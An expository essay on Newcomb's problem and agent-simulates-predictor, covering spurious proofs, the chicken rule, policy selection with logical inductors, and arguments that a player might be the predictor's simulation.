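The player's calculation is far too long for the predictor to run, but the predictor can still forecast the choice, because steps 2 and 3 show in a few lines that the player takes both boxes whatever the forecast is. The predictor finds this proof and leaves the opaque box empty, so the player collects $1,000.

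The predictor needs its stronger axioms to complete the proof, because it must show that the player's search won't find a worthless theorem in favor of one-boxing. To show this, it must assume that the player's axioms are consistent.

Now suppose the predictor can run a million steps of computation and the player only a thousand. This player can't work out the forecast, so it has to rely on its general knowledge that the predictor is right about players like itself. Given that, one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000. The player therefore takes one box, which is full because the predictor has already simulated all thousand of the player's steps.

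The strong player has the computing power to make a forecast false but never does so. The power alone does no harm, since a program that runs on an enormous computer and returns 1 without using that power still gets the million. The strong player loses the million because it learns the forecast and then acts on it.

### Proving what one will not do

A player this strong may also be able to work out its own choice before making it, which causes a different problem. Once it has proved that it will not take one box, every statement that begins "if I take one box" counts as true. It can then prove that one-boxing would yield $1,000,000, but also that it would yield nothing, or $42.

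Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, shows how a false valuation of this kind can make itself true. A player may take either $5 or $10. For each option it goes down a list of possible payoffs and keeps the first one that it can prove, using an oracle for provability. The list for the $10 option happens to start with 0, the list for the $5 option starts with 5, and the player knows this. Then:

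1. Suppose the axioms prove that the player takes the $5.
2. They then prove that it doesn't take the $10, and therefore also that "if the player takes the $10, it gets 0".
3. Since 0 comes first on the list, the player records 0 for the $10 option. It records 5 for the other.
4. It takes the $5.

So if the axioms prove that the player takes the $5, it takes the $5. The axioms can also prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem they prove that the player takes the $5. The player then takes the $5, having used only true theorems.

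The argument depends on what the player knows about its own search. If it worked for any search order, the same argument would also prove that the player takes the $10, which would be a contradiction. In the simplest version of Newcomb's problem, where the prediction is another call to agent(), the same thing happens if the list for one-boxing starts with $0 and the list for two-boxing starts with $1,000. The player two-boxes, although it could have proved from the text of world() alone that one-boxing yields a million.

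Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* uses no oracle. A program accepts a proof from a separate proof searcher, checks it, and takes whatever action the proof shows to be best. Action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10. The searcher looks only for a proof of X: "action 1 yields 5, and any other action would yield at most 5." If it finds one, the program takes action 1, and X is true because the program took no other action. By Löb's theorem, X is therefore provable, so the searcher finds the proof and the program takes action 1 and gets 5.

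That searcher is malicious, but Slepnev points out that an ordinary one could do the same by accident. Suppose the program must finish a long calculation before it receives the 10. A straightforward proof that 10 is available has to include the whole calculation, while the proof of X can skip it and be short. A searcher that tries actions with shorter proofs first might then find X. If the long calculation ended in 0 instead of 10, the program would make the right choice, but possibly for the same bad reason.

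### The chicken rule

The usual fix is for the player to apply the diagonal step to its own reasoning. If it proves that it won't take an action, it takes that action. Nesov formulated this in 2011 as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity." People call it the chicken rule, or playing chicken with the universe, after the game in which two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses.

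Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, which credits the basic idea to Nesov and Slepnev together, builds a complete player around it. UDT stands for updateless decision theory, under which a player rates an action by what follows logically from its program's returning that action. The player has an oracle for provability in some set of axioms S, and does three things in order:

1. If S proves that the player doesn't take some action, it takes that action.
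2. Otherwise, it finds for each action a payoff that S proves would follow.
3. It takes the action with the highest payoff.

In the simplest version of Newcomb's problem, S proves from the text of world() alone that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing yields $1,000. Suppose S also proved that one-boxing yields $42. The payoff can't be both amounts, so S would prove that the player doesn't one-box. The first instruction would then make the player one-box, and S would have proved something false. So if S proves only true statements, the player finds the right payoffs and no others, and takes one box.

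We can see from outside that the player one-boxes, because we assume that S is sound. S can't prove its own soundness, so the player's reasoning leaves both choices open.

Benson-Tilsen proves that in the model with lists, if the player doesn't know the payoffs in advance, the only lists that guarantee the best choice start, for every action, with the highest possible payoff or something higher. This amounts to the chicken rule. If the axioms proved that the player doesn't take some action, they would also prove that this action yields the top payoff, so the player would record that payoff and take an action the axioms had ruled out.

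Benson-Tilsen admits that the rule has a drawback, because it makes the player deliberately undermine its knowledge of itself. It is also unclear whether a player that could edit its own program would keep the rule. Nor does the rule extend easily to players that reason with probabilities, because the expected result of an action is undefined when the probability of taking it is zero. In one framework, a rule of taking any action that has probability zero might only raise that probability to something infinitely small.

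A little uncertainty about one's own action doesn't solve the problem either. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, imagine a player that would take the best action only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. If the player reasons evidentially, it treats taking that action as a sign that its circuits are damaged, so it might rate the action below a worse one.

### A limit on the search

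In 2012 Vladimir_Nesov described a version of the rule that needs no oracle, for players with a finite search that goes through proofs in order of length. It uses three numbers:

- L is a length that covers both of the proofs the player ought to find, that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and that two-boxing yields $1,000.
- N is the number of steps the search needs to get through all proofs up to length L.
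- M is a larger number of steps, enough to get through all proofs up to slightly more than twice L.

The player first runs its search for a fixed number of steps. If the search concludes that the player will take a particular action, the player does the opposite. With a check of N steps, the player can't learn its choice before it has found the two proofs it needs. But it might still find a false valuation along with them, so Nesov extends the check to M steps.

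Suppose the search proved within N steps that one-boxing yields nothing. That proof and the proof of one-boxing's correct value would each have at most L symbols. Together they would prove that the player doesn't one-box, in a proof only a little longer than 2L. The search would find this proof within M steps, and the player would respond by one-boxing. The axioms would then have proved something false, so a sound search never proves that one-boxing yields nothing.

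Suppose L is 1,000 symbols, the joint proof is 2,050 symbols, and the search tries every text in a two-symbol alphabet. It then has to check about 10^316 times as many texts to protect the player for M steps as for N. A program could now carry out the rule in principle, but in practice only for very short proofs or with a much better search.

A commenter asked whether raising the limit might also change L. The limit is part of the player's program, and a proof about a longer program can be longer. Nesov agreed that this could happen, though not in Newcomb's problem, where the two proofs don't depend on how the player works internally. In general, the player needs a value of L that is still large enough after M is set.

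### Keeping the forecast out of reach

None of this helps the strong player in Slepnev's game. It two-boxes because of its valuations, which are correct given the forecast it has calculated. A commenter on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* concedes that the approach has no good answer to this problem.

Nesov proposes applying the diagonal step to the predictor's answer. The idea comes from the Prisoner's Dilemma. To cooperate there, a player has to prove "if I cooperate, the other side cooperates", but doesn't have to know what either side will do. Similarly, the player in Newcomb's problem would like to know that the forecast matches its choice without knowing the forecast.

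Let the predictor search only for a proof of one-boxing, with whatever little power it has, and forecast two-boxing if it finds none. The player then begins with a check:

```
def agent():
    if proves_within(M, "predictor() == 1"):
        return 2
    return best_proved_action()
```

This is Marion's rule about a full box, with a limit on the search. As with Marion, if both sides' axioms are sound, the player can't find the proof, so it can't learn within M steps that the predictor has forecast one-boxing. Nesov hopes this makes the player simple enough for the weak predictor to predict.

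Slepnev asked whether the predictor would then simply forecast two-boxing. Nesov answered that the check is meant to make a one-boxing forecast unpredictable but still possible. Wei Dai replied that neither he nor Slepnev understood this. If the predictor forecasts one-boxing, the record of its run is a proof that it does, and a player that searches all proofs up to a sufficient length will find it. Dai didn't see how the check could prevent this except by making the predictor forecast two-boxing.

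Nesov replied that the player doesn't search that far. M is tiny compared with the number of steps the player could take, and the player decides as soon as it proves that, if it takes one box, the predictor will have forecast that choice. Suppose the predictor can run a million steps, M is 10,000, and the player could run a trillion. The player runs its check and finds nothing. If it soon proves that one-boxing yields $1,000,000, it takes one box, perhaps after 20,000 steps in all. The predictor can simulate all of those steps, so it fills the box.

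This answers Dai's objection, but it also changes the purpose of the diagonal step. The strong player avoids simulating the predictor by stopping early, so in effect it wins by acting like the weak player with a thousand steps. The diagonal step only guards against the player finding a short proof of the forecast before it stops.

The plan depends on the player finding a short proof that links the forecast to its choice, and Nesov did not show that such a proof exists. He listed a formal proof that both sides arrive at one-boxing as an open problem.

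Dai also asked how a player can tell which parts of the world it should keep itself from predicting. Nesov said that the post didn't offer a complete decision procedure, and suggested that a player might keep itself from predicting all sorts of facts. On this view, a player controls an event if it can predict the event only by assuming what it will do itself.

### Stronger axioms or more computation

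LaVictoire later considered both ways of splitting the two advantages in Slepnev's game between the two sides. One side reasons in PA, and the other in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can prove that PA is sound.

In the case that ends well, the predictor searches PA proofs of unlimited length, and the player searches ZFC proofs up to a fixed length. The player looks for a proof that some action yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and takes the first action for which it finds such a proof. The chicken rule is already built in because the search starts from the highest payoff.

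The player can't run the predictor's search, but it can prove that the predictor will be right. ZFC proves that PA is sound, so if PA proves that the player one-boxes, the player does. If the player one-boxes, PA proves it, because the player's run is finite and can be written out step by step as a proof. So the player proves that one-boxing yields $1,000,000. If ZFC is consistent, the player finds no proof that either action yields $1,001,000, so it takes one box.

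If the two searches are exchanged, the player goes through all PA proofs and learns the forecast, while the predictor checks ZFC proofs up to a limit. If the forecast is one-boxing, the player proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000, and if it is two-boxing, that taking both yields $1,000. The player takes both boxes in either case, and the predictor has a short ZFC proof that it will.

*Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles*, which carries out an idea of Jessica Taylor's, replaces the limits on length with oracles. The side with less computation has a halting oracle. The side with more has an oracle one level up, which also answers questions about what programs with a halting oracle do. Its axioms are PA together with every true statement of the form "all numbers have this property", where a program can check the property for any single number. The consistency of PA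 is such a statement. The results are the same:

| | Player has | Predictor has | Player's winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player trusts predictor | Stronger axioms, less computation | Weaker axioms, more computation | $1,000,000 |
| Player simulates predictor | Weaker axioms, more computation | Stronger axioms, less computation | $1,000 |

The version with oracles simplifies the proofs because there is no need to track their length, but it is further from anything one could build. Both versions assume that ZFC is consistent.

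In these theorems too, the player who wins the million can't calculate the forecast. The proofs show that it instead needs a reason to trust the predictor. In the version with limits on length, the losing player has no such reason. PA doesn't prove that ZFC is consistent, so the player can't prove that the predictor's forecasts are reliable. In the version with oracles, the losing player has the consistency of ZFC as an axiom, but it still learns the forecast and takes both boxes.

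### Choosing a policy early

A player could also decide what to do before it has calculated much, and then keep to the decision. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the general idea with a blackmail case. A researcher can release a virus that will cost a stock-trading program $150 million unless it pays $100 million, but will release it only if confident that the program will pay. A program that decides after the release pays, since $100 million is the smaller loss, but one that picks in advance the best policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) refuses to pay, so the researcher never releases the virus.

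The player in Slepnev's game learns the forecast by thinking, not by observing anything like the virus, so "in advance" has to mean early in its calculation. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (abramdemski, 2017) makes this precise with a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It works like a market in which simple programs bet on statements. The prices serve as probabilities and improve the longer the market runs. An inductor with enough time also learns to rely on stronger axioms, so the player and the predictor differ only in computing time.

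Suppose the player can run the market for n steps. The player first runs it for a much smaller number of steps, f(n), and uses those early prices to choose a policy. The policy then determines how to act on the prices after n steps. The predictor runs its own market for g(n) steps, which is fewer than n but far more than f(n). If n is a million, f(n) might be 20 and g(n) might be 1,000.

After 20 steps, the player has no idea what the forecast will be, but the prices can already reflect that predictors tend to fill the box for players whose policy is to one-box, so the player adopts that policy. The predictor has time to repeat those 20 steps, sees the resulting policy, and fills the box. After a million steps, the player knows that the box is full, but it still follows its policy and takes only that box.

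If the predictor fills the box whenever it gives one-boxing a probability of at least 95%, a policy of one-boxing just over 95% of the time wins slightly more than always one-boxing, about $1,000,050 on average. All of this holds only in the long run, as n grows. For any particular n, the predictor's probabilities may still be wrong.

abramdemski calls the method a dirty trick, because everything depends on f. If the player chooses too early, its beliefs are still chaotic and it may adopt a silly policy. If it chooses too late, it already knows the forecast. The post gives no principle for finding the point in between. In *Predictable Exploration* the goal is likewise to decide at the earliest stage where one can do so sensibly, with no account of what "sensibly" means.

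In the comments, Stuart Armstrong proposed checking for such problems at the start and deciding then how to handle them. abramdemski answered that a newly opened market can't identify them. Richard Ngo suggested adding a stage in which still earlier prices determine how to use the early ones. Martín Soto replied that this gives the player more chances to avoid learning too much, but makes the decision depend more on poorly informed prices.

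The method also fails on a problem called Troll Bridge, for a reason much like the one that made a player take $5 instead of $10. The player occasionally picks a policy at random, so that it can find out whether it has wrongly judged an action to be bad. Staying on this side of the bridge pays 5. Crossing pays 10 unless the player crosses as one of these experiments, in which case a troll blows up the bridge and the player gets 0. If the player can prove that crossing yields 0, it crosses only as an experiment, so crossing does yield 0. By Löb's theorem, the player can therefore prove that crossing yields 0, and from then on it stays put.

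A slower f only delays this. Paul Christiano doubted the argument and asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the market's money wanted to cross. abramdemski expected the proof to ruin that trader, but agreed that somebody should check it more carefully.

### Is the predictor simply poor?

A two-boxer can deny that this is a problem. The strong player knows what is in the opaque box when it chooses, as if the box were transparent, so causal and evidential decision theory both recommend taking both boxes for the extra $1,000. In Slepnev's game the opaque box is empty, so one-boxing would earn nothing. The player would have been richer with a different program, but it can't get that money now.

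The predictor's good record is no reason to one-box either. Take the earlier predictor that stops after a million steps and forecasts two-boxing. If 1,000 players who calculate for longer have all taken both boxes, it has been right 1,000 times. It would have made the same forecast for a strong player who took one box, and that player would have found the box empty. The usual calculation for one-boxing assumes that the predictor is equally accurate about both kinds of player. This predictor is right about strong players only when they two-box, so a strong player should expect $1,000 from two-boxing and nothing from one-boxing.

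That defense works well against a predictor that reacts only to the length of a calculation. It works less well in Slepnev's game, where the predictor would fill the box for a strong player if it could find a short proof that the player one-boxes. A player that settles on one box early gives the predictor a chance to find such a proof. So someone writing the player's program has good reason to make it settle on one box early, even if a player that has already learned the forecast has no reason to wish it had taken less money.

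In *Is agent simulates predictor a fair problem*, the person who raised the question accepts that predictive power can hurt a player, saying "that's just life when interacting with other agents". In some games, other players have a reason to remove someone who is too rational. On this view the problem is unfair, because the prediction depends on how complicated the player's program is and not only on what it chooses. A commenter who had defined three classes of fair problems for UDT found that this problem fits none of them.

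Another commenter saw no point in a definition that excludes a problem people might be able to solve. If one decision theory does well here and another does well elsewhere, a player could work out which kind of problem it faces and then pick the theory to match. That seems right as long as the player can recognize the problem before calculating the forecast, which was also the difficulty with Armstrong's suggestion.

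The discussion also considers a long series of games, in which the predictor does better. Both sides know how all the earlier games went, and the predictor learns from the player's past choices, so it no longer matters how long the player's program runs. One such predictor starts with an empty box and then always forecasts the player's previous choice. Over 100 games, a player who always takes both boxes collects $100,000, and one who always takes one box collects $99,000,000. A causal decision theorist would also take one box in most of these games, because each choice affects what goes into the next box. In the last game, the theory again recommends taking both, because there is no next box to affect.

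## Whether the player might be the simulation

A causal decision theorist may have a reason to one-box even in a single game. If the predictor runs a copy of the player before filling the box, the copy's choice determines whether the box is full, and the player may be unable to tell whether it is the copy or the original.

The argument for one-boxing on these grounds has four premises:

1. A nearly perfect predictor has to run a copy of the player.
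2. The copy can't tell that it is a copy, because it has the player's memories and goes through the same thoughts.
3. The player should therefore give some probability q to being the copy.
4. The copy wants the original to get as much money as possible.

Aaronson argued in 2005 that the player might be the simulation. He defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behavior, so a perfect simulation of you is you. Pinching yourself can't show that you are real, because the simulation does the same. Aaronson therefore opens only one box, and he thinks the possibility of being the simulation explains how your choice can affect the contents without influencing the past.

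Neal had the idea about twenty years earlier, but the journal *Mind* rejected the paper. A short version appeared in Neal's *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), and Neal worked out the details in 2026.

### The causal calculation

The table shows what the original wins, depending on who "you" are and what the other one does:

| Your choice | You are real, copy took one box | You are real, copy took both | You are the copy, original takes one box | You are the copy, original takes both |
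|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Gain from one-boxing | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Two-boxing is still better in the first two columns, but one-boxing is better in the last two. A causal decision theorist therefore has to weigh the columns, and one-boxing wins if

1,000,000q > 1,000(1 − q),

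which means that q is above 1/1,001, or just under 0.1%. If q is 1/2, one-boxing is worth $499,500 more.

Evidential decision theory also recommends taking one box here. If q is 1/2 and the predictor's accuracy is R, Neal calculates an advantage of $999,000R. When R is close to 1, this is twice the causal figure, because an evidential theorist also treats their own choice as a sign that the other will choose the same.

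The causal threshold is so low that even a faint suspicion of being the copy can be enough to favor one-boxing. Suppose you think there is a 1% chance that the predictor uses simulation, and that if it does, you are equally likely to be the copy or the original. Then q is 0.5%, and one-boxing is worth $4,005 more than two-boxing (0.005 × $1,000,000 − 0.995 × $1,000). Neal leaves this kind of doubt aside and assumes that players know how the predictor works.

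Nozick supported two-boxing by imagining a friend who can see into both boxes and who, whatever they see, would want you to take both. Neal replied in a 2006 paper that the friend may not exist if you are in a simulation, and that a friend who understood the situation would advise taking one box. The second claim seems right only if the friend also can't tell whether they are real, because a friend who knew that both of you were real would still recommend both boxes.

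### Does accurate prediction need a copy?

Aaronson thought so because a player can base the choice on any memory. Neal adds that the choice might depend on whether a certain memory surfaces, or on whether the player's pencil breaks during a calculation. Simulating the room as well, as Aaronson supposed, works only if the room is sealed off from the outside.

This applies only to very high accuracy. A predictor that sorts people into categories and is right 80% of the time doesn't run a copy of the player, and Neal takes both boxes against it. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) gives the example of a predictor that examines the player's DNA at birth. A player who follows causal theory then takes both boxes, even if they decide years before the game, as long as they decide after they are born.

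One of Aaronson's readers, Wolfgang, pointed out that the argument could make copies unnecessary. If the argument became famous and everybody accepted it, the predictor would only have to check whether a player knew it. The predictor could then fill the box for almost everyone, and players would do better by taking both boxes.

Aaronson later replied that the share of two-boxers would settle at an equilibrium if the predictor could identify each player's type with some error rate, and left the calculation to the reader. In one equilibrium, the share of two-boxers equals the error rate. If both are 10%, then 9% of all players are two-boxers the predictor identifies correctly, and another 9% are one-boxers it mistakes for two-boxers. So when the predictor classifies someone as a two-boxer, it is equally likely to be right whether or not it fills the box. If it leaves the box empty for 1 in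 800 of these people, one-boxing and two-boxing pay the same on average. The predictor doesn't simulate anyone, so players in this population have no reason to wonder whether they are copies.

It is also unclear whether anyone could copy a person well enough. Quantum mechanics rules out duplicating an unknown quantum state, so a perfect copy of a brain is impossible. A rougher copy might be enough if thinking depends only on large-scale features, such as the strengths of the connections between neurons. Neal thinks that creating a conscious being much like the player is probably possible in principle, but that for some players this being would often choose differently.

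Errors unrelated to the simulation weaken the argument less. Neal imagines a perfect simulation followed by a careless assistant who sometimes fills the box wrongly. If the assistant makes a mistake 30% of the time, the copy still raises the chance of a full box from 30% to 70% by choosing one box, which is worth $400,000 in expectation. At q = 1/2, a causal decision theorist still expects $199,500 more from one-boxing.

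### Could the player be the copy?

Even a perfect simulation might not be conscious. Neal assumes functionalism, the view that a mind depends on how its parts work together and not on what they are made of. On that view, a sufficiently detailed simulation has experiences like the player's. Someone who rejects functionalism may think the simulation is a "zombie", which behaves like a person but experiences nothing. The player would then know that they weren't the simulation, so q would be 0, and Neal thinks the player should treat the predictor like one that uses categories.

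The zombie would reason the same way, say it knew it was conscious, and take both boxes. The predictor would therefore leave the opaque box empty, and you would get $1,000. A causal decision theorist would accept this as the unlucky result of a prediction you couldn't influence.

Neal's 2006 paper compares the usual argument for two-boxing with John Searle's Chinese Room. Searle imagined a person who answers questions in Chinese by following a program's rules without understanding the language, and concluded that a computer running the program wouldn't understand it either. If the person memorized the whole program, nothing outside the person could be doing the understanding. But Neal points out that running the program mentally would take about a billion times our speed and memory, so we have little idea what might go on in such a person's head. Similarly, Neal thinks people grant Newcomb's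 predictor extraordinary powers but still assume, as in ordinary life, that the player knows who they are.

The question of consciousness doesn't arise for Constructor Theory's puppy-collecting automaton. The automaton and its simulation have the same program and inputs, and neither can detect which one it is, so they must follow a rule that both can carry out. The simulation has to allow for the possibility that its choice will determine what goes into the boxes, so it opens one box, and the real automaton does the same.

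Neal agrees that a program is much easier to copy than a person, but doubts that the right choice for a person must also be right for an artificial intelligence. It isn't clear whether two identical runs of a conscious program create two conscious beings or one. The same question arises for a single computer that carries out every step twice to catch errors.

### How likely is it?

In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Elga (2004) argues that someone who knows they have an exact duplicate should give equal probability to being either one. In his example, Dr. Evil is about to bomb the Earth from the moon when he receives a message from a group of philosophers. They have made a duplicate of him in a replica of his base, and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. The duplicate is reading the same message. Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should think there is a 50% chance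 that he is the duplicate, and should surrender.

Elga supports the 50% figure with a simpler case. Researchers duplicate a man called Al in his sleep, and also toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. Al and the duplicate wake up in states that feel exactly the same. The argument has three steps:

1. Whoever wakes up should give heads a probability of 10%, because waking up reveals nothing about the coin.
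2. Learning "I am Al" shouldn't change this, because the duplication happens whichever way the coin lands.
3. Learning "either it was heads and I am Al, or it was tails and I am the duplicate" shouldn't change it either.

In the third step, Elga imagines that the researchers let only Al wake up after heads and only the duplicate after tails. Anyone who wakes up knows that one of these two things has happened, but Elga argues that they have learned nothing about the coin. Together, the three steps give "heads and Al" and "heads and duplicate" a probability of 5% each and the two tails cases 45% each, so the probability of being Al is 50%.

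Weatherson (2005) objects in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?* that rules like Elga's confuse having no idea of the odds with knowing that they are even, and that they lead to incoherent results in some paradoxical cases. Marcoci (2018) argues in *Monty Hall saves Dr. Evil* that Elga's reasoning contains the same kind of mistake that leads people to keep their first door in the Monty Hall problem.

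Newcomb's player doesn't need Elga's exact figure. A player who can say only that q lies between 1% and 90% should still one-box, because the whole range is above 1/1,001. The objections matter more for a player who refuses to give q even a rough lower limit.

A player who believes in such a powerful predictor might also suspect that there is no real game and the money doesn't exist. This possibility doesn't affect the comparison between the choices as long as neither would earn anything in that case.

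### What the copy wants

Suppose the copy doesn't care about the original. If you are the copy, the predictor will probably end the simulation as soon as you choose, so nothing you do will benefit you. You may as well assume that you are real. Causal theory then recommends two boxes again, and evidential theory still recommends one.

Wolfgang asked Aaronson what the simulated player finds in the box. Aaronson answered that it doesn't matter. In his view, the possibility of being the copy should affect what you do, but your goal is still to earn money for the real player, even if the copy vanishes right after choosing.

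Aaronson noticed that this conflicts with a puzzle from his own lecture. In his version of the Dr. Evil story, Austin Powers puts the duplicate on Earth, so if Dr. Evil destroys the Earth, there is a 50% chance he kills himself. This threat works only if the duplicate cares about its own survival, whereas Newcomb's copy is supposed to care only about the original. Aaronson suggested that the difference might come from how the problems are stated, since Newcomb's problem specifies a goal for the real player but no interests for a copy.

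Another reader, Vilhelm S, pointed out that Aaronson had changed Elga's story, in which the duplicate suffers if it doesn't surrender. In Aaronson's version, Dr. Evil can reason that if he is the duplicate, his button does nothing, and if he is the original, the laser will kill only a duplicate he doesn't care about, so he can fire either way. Aaronson replied that perfect copies must make the same choice, so if Dr. Evil is the duplicate and fires, the original also fires and kills him.

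That reply also makes the argument about Newcomb's problem unnecessary. If the copy and the original must choose alike, a player who accepts that as a reason to one-box can do so even when certain of being the original. A causal decision theorist won't accept it, because neither one's choice causes the other's, so Aaronson needs the premise about what the copy wants to persuade them.

Neal defends that premise by arguing that it would be bizarre for the copy to have no sympathy for someone with almost identical thoughts, especially when it can't be sure that it isn't that person. Neal also notes that people change from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about "me" in that narrow sense would have no reason to care about their own future. In 2006 Neal mentioned an easier case, in which the player had always planned to give the money to charity, so the copy and the original would want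 the same thing.

The copy needs to care only a little about the original's money. If q is 1/2 and you would value that money c times as much as the copy as you would as the original, one-boxing is better when 1,000,000c exceeds 1,000, or when c is more than a thousandth. The LessWrong post *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* makes the same case for one-boxing. It acknowledges that the copy might not care about the original's money, but suggests that anyone designing a player would want to build this concern in.

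### Is it still Newcomb's problem?

In the usual story, the player knows that the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty. A player who might be the copy can't be sure of that, because the copy hears that the boxes are ready when they are not.

Neal accepts that this may break the rules of the problem. If it does, Neal says, no valid version of Newcomb's problem has a nearly perfect predictor. If it doesn't, causal and evidential theory both recommend taking one box against such a predictor, so the case can't show which theory is right. Either way, Neal thinks, the strong appeal of one-boxing against a nearly perfect predictor doesn't support evidential theory. An evidential theorist can reply that one-boxing also seems right to many people when the predictor is only 90% accurate, and such a predictor may not involve a copy of the player.

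Some commenters on *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* objected that a theory which lets a choice affect an earlier prediction is no longer causal decision theory. The post's writer answered by listing the events in order: the predictor scans the player, runs the copy, sees its choice, and fills the box, and then the real player chooses. Every cause comes before its effect, and the player is only unsure whether they are making the copy's choice or the real player's. Another reply compared this to knowing that you are descended from a famous person but not whether you are the grandchild or the great-grandchild. I find this convincing because the argument uses an ordinary causal theory and changes only what the player believes about their situation.

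### One-boxing in the simulation, two-boxing in the game

The player would earn the most, $1,001,000, if the copy took one box and the original took both. Jeff Erickson, a reader of Aaronson's post, jokingly proposed to take only the simulated first box so that the real Erickson could have both real ones. Aaronson replied that the real Erickson would take one box too, since the two are "the same" person.

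As a program, the plan looks like this:

```
def split_player(place):
    return 1 if place == "simulation" else 2
```

The program wins $1,001,000 if the predictor runs it with the input "simulation" and the real game gives it the input "game". But a careful predictor gives the copy the same input the player will get. Both runs then receive "game", both return 2, and the player gets $1,000. The plan works only if the two inputs differ in a way that lets the player work out which run it is in, so a different coin toss in each run wouldn't be enough.

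A predictor might overlook a detail that the player can notice. Suppose the real room always smells of fresh paint, and the simulation leaves out the smell 99% of the time. A player who smells no paint knows they are the copy and takes one box. If q was 1/2 to begin with, a player who smells paint should think they are 100 times as likely to be real as simulated, so q falls to 1/101. This is still above 1/1,001, so they should take one box. If they took both, they would average 0.99 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $991,000.

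If the simulation leaves out the smell 99.95% of the time, q falls to 1/2,001 for a player who smells paint. Taking both boxes on smelling paint then averages $1,000,500, which is $500 more than always taking one box. For the plan to work, the clue must be more than 1,000 times as likely in the real game as in the simulation, and the player must know this.

Kovarik and colleagues describe a Prisoner's Dilemma in which players have an obvious clue to whether they are simulated. Before choosing, two players watch a simulation of themselves playing the game, but the simulated players have nothing to watch. Anyone who sees a simulation therefore knows that they are real and that their choice can't influence what the other player has seen. Both defect, as they would have done without the simulation. The nested simulations from the earlier section remove this clue, because most of the simulated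 players also watch a simulation.

### Several unreliable simulations

Neal also considers a predictor that runs the player three times and goes by the majority. This would be pointless if all the runs came out the same, so Neal supposes that the player and the copies each randomize, taking one box with probability p. The predictor fills the box if at least two of the three copies one-box, which has probability

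3p²(1 − p) + p³.

The average winnings are $1,000,000 times this probability, plus $1,000 times the probability that the real player takes both boxes:

| p | Probability of a full box | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | $500,500.00 |
| 0.9 | 97.2% | $972,100.00 |
| 0.99 | 99.9702% | $999,712.00 |
| 0.999833 | 99.99999% | $1,000,000.08 |
| 1 | 100% | $1,000,000.00 |

Let e be the small probability of taking both boxes. The real player gains $1,000e on average. The box is empty only if at least two copies take both boxes, which has a probability of about 3e² and so costs about $3,000,000e² on average. The gain exceeds the cost by the most, about eight cents, when e is 1/6,000. With only one copy, the cost would be $1,000,000e, so randomizing would never pay.

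More copies make randomizing more profitable. With 101 copies, if a player one-boxes 75% of the time, the majority of copies will almost always one-box, and the player averages about $1,000,250. As the number of copies grows, the predictor comes closer to the one-half rule, under which a player who one-boxed 51% of the time averaged $1,000,490.

Neal then checks whether the player would want to randomize while deciding. With three copies and one original, you have a 3/4 chance of being a copy. Your choice as a copy matters only if the other two copies disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). One-boxing is therefore better than two-boxing by

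−(1/4) × $1,000 + (3/4) × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000.

This is zero at p = 0.999833, which also maximizes the average winnings. If p were slightly higher, the other copies would disagree less often and two-boxing would look better, which would push p back down. If p were slightly lower, one-boxing would look better and push it back up. Neal takes the result to refute the idea that the player and the copies are one person who must always make the same choice, since they do better here when they can choose differently.

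The formula is also zero at p = 0.000167. Below that value, almost all the copies take both boxes, so a single copy that takes one box is very unlikely to change the majority. A causal decision theorist who expects this will take both boxes and get about $1,000. With one copy, the possibility of being simulated was enough reason to one-box whatever the other did, but with three, the player also needs some confidence that the other copies will one-box.
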